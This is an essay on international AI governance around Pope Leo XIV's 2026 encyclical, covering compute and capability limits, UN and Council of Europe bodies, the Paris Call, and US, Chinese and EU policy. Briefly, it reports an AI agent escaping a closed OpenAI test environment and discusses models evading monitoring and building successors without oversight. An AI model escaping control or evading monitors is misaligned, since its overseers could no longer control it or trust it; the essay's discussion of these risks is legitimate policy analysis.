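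Distillation is the least expensive way around controls on training computation. A developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker one to imitate them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had fine-tuned several small models on 800,000 examples produced with its large reasoning model R1. One of them beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and programming tests. An inspector who counted only the operations used in fine-tuning would record a tiny training run. To prevent such evasion, the agency would have to monitor customers as well as developers to see who was collecting answers from the strongest models.

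Stealing a model is simpler still, because a thief can copy its weights and leave the original in place, whereas taking 8 kilograms of plutonium leaves the inventory short. The thief can then run the copy on a small fraction of the chips that trained the model.

A compute limit would still be useful. The most capable models currently come from very large training runs, so an agency that monitored those runs would see most of the danger early. The limit would eventually stop working, though, and the agency would need another measure by then.

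### Limits on capability instead

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested measuring AI models rather than computing hardware. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, published figures on how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 predict text, and proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on this and other measurements. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that AI should empower people and leave them in control of the future, and gave this as the reason both to keep building it and to limit how far it surpasses people.

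The measure, called perplexity, shows how well a model predicts text. Before each word, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If it typically gives the right word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten words. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called the "loss", which here would be about 2.3. Lower values mean better predictions. Better algorithms lower the loss just as more chips do, so a limit based on this measure would also cover developers whose efficient algorithms keep them under a compute limit.

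Altman and Brockman want the limits to loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what a model does. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they do not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In September an AI agent had broken out of a closed test environment at OpenAI. The company says it then paused work on its strongest models and lost ground to competitors as a result. That is a fair argument for common rules, but a rule that no one enforced would be fragile, since the next company in that position might decide not to pause.

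In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he found three faults with loss as a limit. One is that loss describes only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text. Much recent progress comes from the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for doing them well.

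At least for older models, a lower loss does not always mean greater capability. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, Kaplan compared OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and let the more capable o3 through.

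His second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as strong. The third is that a limit on one stage of training would push companies to do more in the other, as navies built more cruisers after the Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships. Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk that a model's behaviour will depart from what people intended. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

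Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add measures of the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last bears directly on his main worry, which is AI systems building their own successors without human oversight. Combining these measures would make cheating harder, but it would also be harder to produce a number that two governments that distrust each other could both accept, and testers would need direct access to the strongest models.

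These company proposals and the chip-counting treaties complement each other, because a capability test cannot be run on a model that nobody knows exists, and a register of chips would show where to look. However, the companies have left out the agency. OpenAI's leaders wanted an international authority with inspectors in 2023, but in 2026 they proposed that the laboratories agree among themselves. Leo asked for independent oversight in October, so a scheme in which each company reports its own scores would not satisfy him.

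### How much of the papal request it would meet

An agency of this kind most closely matches Leo's idea of disarming AI. Two governments that fear each other need credible assurance that the other is keeping to the limit, which inspectors provide. The inspectors would have to visit the leading AI powers, however, so the agency could not repeat the IAEA's exemption for the nuclear powers. Inspections would also do little about autonomous weapons, because the software that lets a drone recognise a tank is small enough to train on a few dozen chips.

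An inspectorate would also serve Leo's preference for reliable systems over extraordinarily powerful ones that nobody can control. If it could delay a model's release until the model passed its tests, it would give that preference legal force. OpenAI's idea of proving the safeguards first is also close to Leo's preference.

The agency would not help the woman whose bank refused her a loan, because a model that scores borrowers can be trained on a single computer and would fall far below any threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to cover lenders would also bring in millions of harmless programs, more than the inspectors could handle. Even for larger models, the agency could supply the shared standards and independent oversight that Leo asked for, but not the remedies.

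An agency modelled on the IAEA would also not help a clerk whose employer replaces her with software. A limit on new models might delay some automation, but companies are still putting existing models to use. Retraining and notice of dismissal are matters for national law and the International Labour Organization, whose methods have almost nothing in common with measuring chips.

An inspectorate might even worsen the problems of data ownership and the power of large companies. If compliance cost a developer $20 million a year, a company that spends $10 billion would barely notice, but a start-up with $30 million would give up. The few firms that Leo calls monopolies in paragraph 109 would then have a treaty protecting them from competitors. Its drafters could reduce this effect by basing fees on company size or by requiring the largest companies to offer access on fair terms, but the second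 measure is market regulation, and nuclear inspectors have no experience of that.

The IAEA's founders made access for poor countries half of the agency's purpose, and popes have valued it as much as safeguards. In May 2026 the Holy See's delegation at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference asked for stronger safeguards and wider access to peaceful nuclear technology, especially for developing countries, according to Independent Catholic News' *Statement of Holy See at UN Treaty on Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). The AI organisation that the Holy See backed in 2023 would have worked only on access. Most designs for an AI agency have kept the IAEA's inspections but left out its help for poor countries.

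In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. An AI agency that gave away the weights of powerful models would run the same risk of misuse. It could instead pay for clinics and schools to use supervised models online, or train local engineers. Funding this help would be a harder problem. Members of the IAEA must pay their share of the cost of inspections, but most of its help for poorer countries depends on voluntary contributions.

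Subsidiarity supports a world inspectorate for the largest training runs but counts against one that also covers much smaller operations. A biology department with 24 good chips for studying proteins would exceed the draft treaty's threshold and have to submit to international supervision, although it threatened nobody. Its national regulator could supervise it instead, with the agency checking the regulator. That would respect the principle, but the agency would again depend on what a government chose to declare, which is the weakness Iraq exploited.

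The IAEA offers a practical answer to John XXIII's condition that all nations consent. No country has to join, and its board includes the members most advanced in nuclear technology and others elected by region. Each board member has one vote and none has a veto, so on a similar AI board the United States and China would always have a vote but would not control the outcome. But if the board found that either of them had broken the limit, it would report the matter to the Security Council, where that country could veto any penalty.

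## UN, treaty and summit bodies that already deal with AI

Governments deal with AI internationally through UN bodies, one treaty, a network of government testing institutes and a series of summit declarations, most of them less than three years old. They have not yet founded an international AI agency with inspectors. In October 2026 Leo XIV asked for shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability, and some of the existing arrangements supply part of this.

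### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, has the text with the broadest support. All 193 of its member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. It is a mild measure, a set of shared principles, because UNESCO recommendations are not binding. Governments only have to report every few years on what they have done about it.

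Several provisions of UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence are close to Pope Leo's positions. The member states agreed that people should not, as a rule, leave life-and-death decisions to AI systems, that AI systems should not have legal personality, and that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China joined that consensus, but its police still use facial recognition on a vast scale.

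The Recommendation has probably done the most good through a questionnaire that UNESCO wrote to go with it. Dozens of governments have used the questionnaire to look for gaps in their laws. A small country's ministry might discover, for example, that no office is responsible for complaints about automated decisions.

The Holy See is a permanent observer at UNESCO, so it had no vote on the Recommendation. Its first observer, in the early 1950s, was Angelo Roncalli, who later became John XXIII and wrote *Pacem in Terris*. According to Catholic Culture's *UNESCO leader hails Pope’s stance on AI, commitment to peace*, UNESCO's director-general, Khaled El-Enany, met Leo on 5 June 2026 and wrote afterwards that the encyclical echoes the agency's work on the Recommendation. Leo spoke about AI at UNESCO's Paris headquarters that September.

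The United States was not a member in 2021. It rejoined in 2023 and has since given notice that it will leave again at the end of December 2026.

### Why the UN's advisers did not propose an agency

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed 39 experts from governments, companies and universities to advise him on AI. One was Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who had advised Pope Francis on the subject. He served in a personal capacity, not as a representative of the Holy See.

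*Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN advisers' final report (September 2024), looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the G7's. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118 took part in none. Most of those 118 were poorer countries, whose citizens use AI under rules they had no part in discussing.

The advisers decided not to recommend an international AI agency yet. They thought governments first needed a common understanding of the risks, about which experts disagreed widely. They also found the comparison with nuclear energy weak. Nuclear energy depends on particular materials that states largely control, whereas "AI" covers a huge range of software, and private companies own many of the most powerful systems. But the advisers wrote that if the risks became more serious, states might need an institution that could monitor, verify and enforce.

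In the meantime they proposed seven smaller steps, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange of technical standards and a fund for poorer countries.

Governments followed roughly this order on climate change, setting up a scientific panel in 1988, receiving its first report in 1990 and agreeing a framework treaty in 1992. The pace was respectable, but the treaty set no binding limits on emissions, and more evidence alone did not produce them. The advisers also did not specify how bad things would have to get before states should consider an agency. A definite trigger, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control and causing deaths, would have made it harder for governments to keep postponing the question.

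### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

UN members accepted two of these proposals in September 2024, and the General Assembly settled the details in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years, with no more than two from any one country. It reviews the evidence once a year and is not allowed to tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments, companies and others discuss that evidence. Both cover only non-military uses of AI.

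The Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, and its delegate accused the UN of overreach.

The first Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026 and lasted two days. IANS's *UN Chief* (2026) describes it as the first at which every country had a seat. Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as his priorities and hoped that the broad attendance would lead to action, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The same day, the Panel presented a preliminary report and warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with what AI systems can do. Guterres drew three warnings from its work: AI had reached a billion users in two years, a few companies and countries held most of the computing power, and machines could now produce persuasive lies. The second is also Leo's complaint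 in paragraph 109 of the encyclical.

Governments did not go to Geneva to negotiate rules, and the Dialogue's mandate provides only for a summary by its chairs. The Panel's report was probably the most useful thing they got from the meeting. The Panel's role is scientific assessment, like that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and the Dialogue is a place to discuss the findings.

A shared assessment is still useful to governments with few AI experts of their own. If a company tells a health minister in Ghana that its model is safe, she can compare that claim with a report by 40 scientists from many countries. But the Panel has no right to see companies' unpublished tests, so it may know less about the newest models than the companies selling them.

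Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, the Holy See's permanent observer in Geneva, read out Leo's message at the AI for Good summit there that week, according to Vatican City State's *WSIS Forum and AI for Good Global Summit 2026 Conclude in Geneva*. The summit is separate from the Dialogue, though the UN scheduled the two together.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The only treaty devoted to AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe may join, and the first ten signatories included the EU, Britain, Israel and the United States.

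The Holy See, an observer at the Council of Europe, was one of 11 non-member states that helped negotiate the Council's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. It was not among the first signatories, but it can sign because it took part in the drafting.

Governments that join the treaty must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Where a system could significantly affect someone's rights, that person must be able to get enough information to contest a decision and have an authority to complain to. Each country must also have an independent body to supervise compliance, and must consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. The parties report to a joint conference, which can make recommendations but cannot impose fines. On the scale of oversight, the treaty counts as binding but very general standards, with reporting.

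The convention has large gaps. It does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these must still comply with international law. A border agency that put a traveller on a watch list could therefore claim the national security exemption. Leo used this case in October as one example of his rule about human oversight.

Research and development is also largely exempt until a system is ready for use, unless testing it could interfere with people's rights. Francis wanted a treaty on "the development and use" of AI, but this one mostly covers use.

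The third gap concerns companies. The negotiators could not agree on whether the duties should apply to private firms in the same way as to public bodies, so each government may either apply them to firms or address the risks by "other appropriate measures". In the earlier example of the woman wrongly refused a loan, the convention would clearly help her if a state-owned bank had turned her down because of her sex. If a private bank had done so, her rights would depend on which option her government had chosen.

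Governments have been much quicker to sign the Council of Europe's AI treaty than to ratify it. It takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and a year after it opened for signature, none of the signatories had ratified it. Until a state ratifies the treaty, its signature mostly commits it not to undermine the treaty's purpose.

### The network of safety institutes

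Since 2023 several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI models. Britain founded the first after hosting a summit at Bletchley Park. In November 2024 ten members formed a network in San Francisco: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China did not join. The Holy See has no such institute and so is not a member of the network.

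The institutes employ people who can examine a model. They might give it a set of hacking tasks and record how many it completes without help. They have also run the same tests on the same model in different countries to check whether the results agree. This work is slow, but a shared standard is impossible without it. If testers in Britain and Japan got different scores from the same model, a limit written into a treaty would mean different things in the two countries.

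The institutes do something close to an audit, but they depend on the companies' cooperation. The British institute, for example, has tested new models before their release under voluntary agreements. A company that disliked its findings could refuse next time, or send the model only a few days before launch, leaving little time to test it.

The institutes also answer to governments with their own interests. In 2025 Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their network later dropped "safety" too, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new names suggest that a minister can easily change an institute's purpose, though they do not prove that the testing got worse.

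### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, most of them by video. The meeting produced a declaration, the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies among the signatories. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies. It adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and leaves out Sakana AI.

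OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion. The Holy See is not listed as either a signatory or a non-signatory.

In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. They promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and tools. They will publish their evaluation results in a standard format, except for sensitive findings, and set up ways to warn each other quickly about serious incidents. Governments will give whistleblowers confidential channels.

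Companies also promise to be able to shut down the models they control, even during training and internal use. That goes further than the Council of Europe's convention, since a model can be dangerous before it is sold. In another passage, which comes close to Leo's concern for people who have been harmed, governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. This might not help a few families in Senegal whose relatives received the wrong doses, because their loss, though terrible, is not large-scale.

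The declaration's wording is weakest where it would demand the most from companies. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company can largely continue what it already does. The signatories agree only to explore whether a formal mechanism for sharing news of incidents would help. They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak.

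An earlier declaration, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, was stricter in one way. Sixteen companies, including Google and Meta, promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level, though each company chose its own level. Judging by the two texts, companies will voluntarily set their own limits or discuss common methods with others, but they have not yet accepted limits set by anyone else.

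### Guterres's deadline

Two weeks after the Paris Call, Guterres and the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, closed a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" with independent and credible oversight, according to Dominican Republic Post's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026). AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

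The next day the UN Secretary-General told the Security Council that accountability must reach the companies too. He argued that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). With that addition, his proposal contains all three elements Leo had named 25 days earlier. Leo also asked for remedies, which accountability doesn't guarantee, since a regulator might fine a company and keep the money rather than compensate the injured person.

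Besides restraint, the summit's participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. These ideas are closer than anything in the Paris Call to what the Holy See supported in 2023, an organisation to spread the benefits of AI.

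In 2023 Guterres favoured an agency inspired by the IAEA. His later term, "framework", is vaguer and could mean a treaty, a General Assembly resolution or a set of voluntary guidelines. He may have chosen it because it would worry fewer governments.

A year is also very short by the UN's standards. Its members agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel with no powers over anyone, and the panel presented its first findings 22 months later. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so the deadline will fall to his successor, whom governments had not yet chosen when he set it. But governments can move fast when they are frightened. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, they negotiated two conventions, on early warning and on assistance, and opened them for signature that September.

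### Which of Leo's three elements is missing

| Arrangement | Shared standards | Independent oversight | Accountability | The Holy See's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's Recommendation | Broad principles | None; governments report on themselves | Left to each country | Observer, with no vote |
| UN Panel and Dialogue | Shared evidence but no standards | None | None | No vote; papal message to a parallel summit |
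| Council of Europe convention | Binding but general | National bodies | Complaints and remedies at home | Helped to negotiate it |
| Safety institutes | Common test methods, in progress | Testing if the company agrees | None | Not a member |
| Paris Call | Promised | "Where appropriate" | Governments recognise the need for clear liability | Not listed as a signatory |
| Guterres's framework | Common baselines and tests | Yes, in a form still to be settled | For companies, by means still to be settled | Leo made a similar request |

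Shared standards exist in outline, and people have some routes to a remedy through national courts, but there is no independent international oversight.

Suppose a developer finds during internal tests that its new model can give a beginner detailed help with a dangerous virus. The developer believes it has fixed the problem and prepares to release the model. The Scientific Panel can read what the company publishes. A safety institute can ask to test the model, but the company can refuse. If the company signed the Paris Call, it decides for itself, at least at first, whether outside evaluation is appropriate. Its own government may have the power to intervene, but people in other countries, who could catch the virus just as easily, depend on that government to act.

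Oversight is probably missing because it requires the most from governments. They can adopt principles without changing anything, and they can leave compensation to their own judges. But a foreign overseer would enter an important company, inspect its confidential information and perhaps publish an embarrassing report.

Since 1990, members of the Council of Europe's anti-torture committee have been able to visit any prison or police station in member countries at very short notice and talk to prisoners in private. The committee normally needs a government's consent to publish a report, and most governments give it. It cannot order a prison to close, but guards know it might visit. The parties to the AI convention could give a similar committee the right to visit developers and regulators, but they would have to amend the treaty. The exemptions for research and national security would also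 keep the new committee out of some of the most important places.

### Many bodies or one?

At the Bridgetown summit, Guterres complained that protections against AI risks remain fragmented, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). This fragmentation is hardest on small countries. Between 9 and 24 November 2026, governments discussed AI in Paris, at the autonomous weapons conference in Geneva, in Bridgetown and at the Security Council in New York. France can send a different expert to each meeting, but a country with four diplomats in Geneva, who also have to cover trade, health and refugees, will miss most of these meetings or attend without having read the papers.

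When several bodies deal with the same subject, powerful countries can also choose whichever one suits them. In the 1980s, when developing countries were resisting stronger patent rules at the World Intellectual Property Organization, the United States and its allies moved the subject into world trade talks. There they could offer access to their markets in exchange, and they got most of what they wanted. A government that disliked strict testing rules at the UN could similarly announce that it preferred the Paris Call.

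The UN Panel and Dialogue exclude military AI, the Council of Europe's convention excludes defence, and the Geneva talks cover only autonomous weapons. None of them covers software that suggests targets for an officer to approve, although Leo's conditions for military AI apply to it.

Yet a single institution would be more vulnerable. The United States voted against the UN's Panel and is leaving UNESCO, but it helped found the network of safety institutes. An American departure would have done far more damage if everything had depended on one organisation. A central body might also have weak rules. In a 2020 paper on whether to centralise AI governance, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp described a dilemma between breadth and depth, in which strict rules keep countries out and rules that everyone can accept demand little. They also warned that a central institution can be slow and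 brittle, which matters more for AI than for most subjects because the technology changes quickly.

Leo XIV asked in October for effective international "institutions", in the plural, so he has not committed himself to one central body. Subsidiarity also favours dividing the work among several bodies. UNESCO, for example, is well placed to advise a school system but not to test whether a model can attack a power grid.

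The case for having several bodies is stronger for standards and advice than for oversight. Two sets of advice on AI in schools do little harm, and a ministry can choose the better one. But if five bodies each do a small part of the inspection of frontier models, a developer can focus on impressing the most sympathetic one, and none of them is responsible when something goes wrong.

Aviation, one of Guterres's examples, combines the two. National regulators license airlines and inspect aircraft. Since 1999 the UN's aviation agency has audited the regulators against common standards, and it publishes the results. The agency cannot ground a plane, but when it reports a serious concern about a country's regulator, other governments may restrict that country's airlines. For AI, the safety institutes could do the testing, and a small international team could check whether they had real access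 to the models, enough time and the freedom to publish. The team might need a few dozen people, far fewer than the IAEA's 848 safeguards staff.

This works in aviation because airlines want to land in other countries, which can refuse them. A bad audit would matter less to an AI developer with a large home market, and hardly at all to one that keeps its strongest model for its own use. The United States and China would also have to let the auditors in, and neither signed even the Paris Call, which would have required much less of them.

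## What the United States, China and the European Union propose

Neither the United States nor China joined the Paris Call. American officials reject global governance of AI and have instead persuaded six companies to promise outside audits. China has founded an international organisation whose main purpose seems to be spreading the technology. The European Union has a binding law with heavy fines, but it has postponed some of the law's most important requirements.

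### The American refusal

Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's science and technology adviser, spoke for the United States at a UN Security Council debate on AI on 24 September 2025. He said the country totally rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). American officials argued that the UN was the wrong place to manage the technology and that countries should keep control of their own AI policies (Digital Watch, *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*). Kratsios repeated the rejection at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, saying that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

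"Centralized control" would describe an agency that licenses models, which few governments have proposed. "Global governance" is much broader, and the Trump administration has applied its objection even to the UN's scientific panel, which cannot give anyone orders. The administration does accept international texts that promote AI. In September 2026, during the US presidency of the G20, a G20 meeting in North Carolina issued *The AI Prosperity Compact*, which begins with productivity, competitiveness and economic growth.

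Kratsios's wish to leave decisions to each country sounds like subsidiarity, and Leo XIV also wants institutions that respect the diversity of nations. But subsidiarity also gives higher authorities the tasks that lower ones cannot do. Kenya's parliament, for example, cannot inspect a laboratory in California, so the principle also supports international oversight.

The American government also regulates AI abroad when it can do so alone. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on advanced chips that requires data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to seek American licences. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using the chips remotely, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). A Brazilian operator must therefore obey a foreign authority that Brazil had no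 part in creating, much like the arrangement Kratsios rejected for Americans. He could reply that a seller may attach conditions to its own goods. Still, the rule shows that American officials consider some international limits on AI workable when the United States sets them.

### The White House Accord

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which required companies to share safety test results with the government. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, explained the reasoning in 2026, calling unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America", the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported.

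The administration has since moved towards voluntary checks. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), leading AI companies agreed in August 2026 to a framework that lets the government review frontier models, but officials did not publish it. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

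The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met Trump's AI task force. By 31 December, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same. A company faces no penalty for missing the deadline, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Standards for the controls and reviews by the boards follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The companies will therefore choose their auditors before the standards for the controls are settled.

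These audits would give Leo part of the independent oversight he wants, and they would also benefit people outside the United States, since companies sell much the same models everywhere. But each company hires its own auditor. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt the following year. In response, Congress created a board that inspects the auditors of listed companies and can punish them. The accord would need a similar body, and perhaps a rule that auditors may publish their findings. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House has considered giving the accord legal force.

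### "Robust" or "globalist" regulation

On 19 November 2026 Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. News agencies disagree about what he said next. A Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", as does IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which takes the quote from the White House press pool. The AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) and the Turkish agency Anadolu Ajansı instead give the phrase as "globalist regulation".

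If Trump said "globalist", he was repeating Kratsios's position, and Congress could still pass a strict American law without contradicting him. If he said "robust", he was also rejecting the national laws that Leo asks for in paragraph 106 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. The rest of the sentence slightly supports this broader reading, because in every version he also opposed "anything to control and stifle" the technology. Both readings are incompatible with the effective international institutions that Leo had called for three weeks earlier.

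### How American officials answered the encyclical

Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, called *Magnifica Humanitas* "profound" the day after its publication, though he admitted he had not read all of it (National Catholic Register's *Vice President Vance*, 2026). A year earlier he had said that the American government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership" on AI and that the Church was (Washington Examiner's *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think*, 2026). This division of roles is convenient for a government, which can welcome the Church's moral leadership without passing a law, but Leo also wants legislation.

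Sacks praised Leo's concern for human dignity. But if governments get sweeping power over AI in the name of safety, he wrote, "how do we prevent it from being used to censor, surveil, and control citizens"? He called this "the real alignment problem", according to MRC Free Speech America's *David Sacks Warns Against Big Government Control Over AI* (2026), an article on a conservative advocacy site.

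Leo should take Sacks's argument seriously, because giving schools, churches and associations a voice, as he wants, would only partly protect against an overbearing ministry. But the argument is stronger against some regulatory powers than others. A ministry that decides which opinions a chatbot may express can easily become a censor, while an inspector who checks whether a model helps people make nerve gas has much less opportunity to censor. Weak regulation also doesn't prevent surveillance, since a government can buy the software from a private company.

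In September 2026 Trump called concerns about AI safety a "HOAX" and a "SICK conspiracy". Later that month, a journalist on the papal plane asked Leo what the United States and China should do to make their AI safe. Without naming either country, Leo said that experts' concerns should be taken seriously and were not "fake news, as some have said", spread for financial or other benefit, according to The Tablet's *Aboard Papal Plane From France, Pope Leo XIV Speaks on AI* (2026). He spoke more sharply about Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, who had announced safeguards for AI but, Leo said, also wanted no limits or government regulation.

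Lotz (2026) reports in *Pope rejects AI "fake news" claims* that a White House official said Trump was referring to the Democrats' use of the issue before the midterm elections. If so, Leo was defending researchers whom Trump had not attacked. But Trump's wording made the confusion likely, and Trump did not share Leo's conclusion that political leaders, AI companies and social organisations should meet to discuss the danger.

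### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. He warned of an AI "monopoly" and offered other countries training, research partnerships and open models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Li meant the dominance of Western companies, whereas Leo's complaint about monopolies would also apply to an equally powerful Chinese company.

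Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and ten African states, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Indonesia and Pakistan also joined, but no major Western power did. WAICO is based in Shanghai and is not part of the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026), although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

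China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists WAICO's aims as international cooperation, global governance, and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI for the benefit of all humanity. WAICO could pursue these aims by running courses and drafting voluntary standards, without inspecting developers. It is therefore closer to the organisation that Archbishop Gallagher supported in 2023 than to an inspectorate, and so far it offers nothing comparable to the independent oversight and remedies that Leo requested in October 2026.

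China's help with AI for developing countries is real but limited. China has offered them 5,000 places on training courses, according to *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), an article from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. If the 134 members of the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN, shared the places equally, each would get about 37. That could still matter a great deal in Laos, where 37 trained engineers might run the government's whole AI programme.

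China also has commercial and political reasons for this generosity. Engineers who learn on Chinese models may keep using them, and China needs partners elsewhere because it is short of American chips. Indonesia and Brazil belong to WAICO and also appear in the American rule on chips, so China and the United States are already competing for influence over the same data centres.

China regulates AI quite strictly at home. Under rules from 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the public generally have to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The content must uphold "core socialist values". This requirement is the danger Sacks described, and it conflicts with Leo's demand that no single ideology dictate the values in AI systems. Xi Jinping called in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for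 safety cooperation* (2026). Leo uses similar words, but he wants people outside the government to be able to check who exercises that control.

The Holy See would also face an obstacle to joining WAICO, because it has no diplomatic relations with Beijing and keeps an embassy in Taiwan.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and is binding in all 27 EU countries. It sorts AI mainly by what people use it for:

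- A few uses are illegal, such as social scoring and software that exploits a child's vulnerability to cause serious harm.
- High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and border control. Developers must test and document these systems, and a trained person must oversee them.
- Developers of general models, such as those behind chatbots, must document them. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes a "systemic risk", and the developer must also test for dangers and report serious incidents.
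- Most other systems face few duties or none, though chatbots must not pass for human.

The rules on high-risk systems come close to what Leo asks for. The overseer must understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for the tendency to trust it too much, and be able to overrule it. The bank employee who confirms 200 refusals an hour is unlikely to meet this standard.

The law also applies to companies outside Europe. A Texas firm that scores loan applicants for a bank in Lyon has to comply. Fines for forbidden uses can reach 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Commission can also demand access to a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to examine it. No UN body has comparable power over AI developers.

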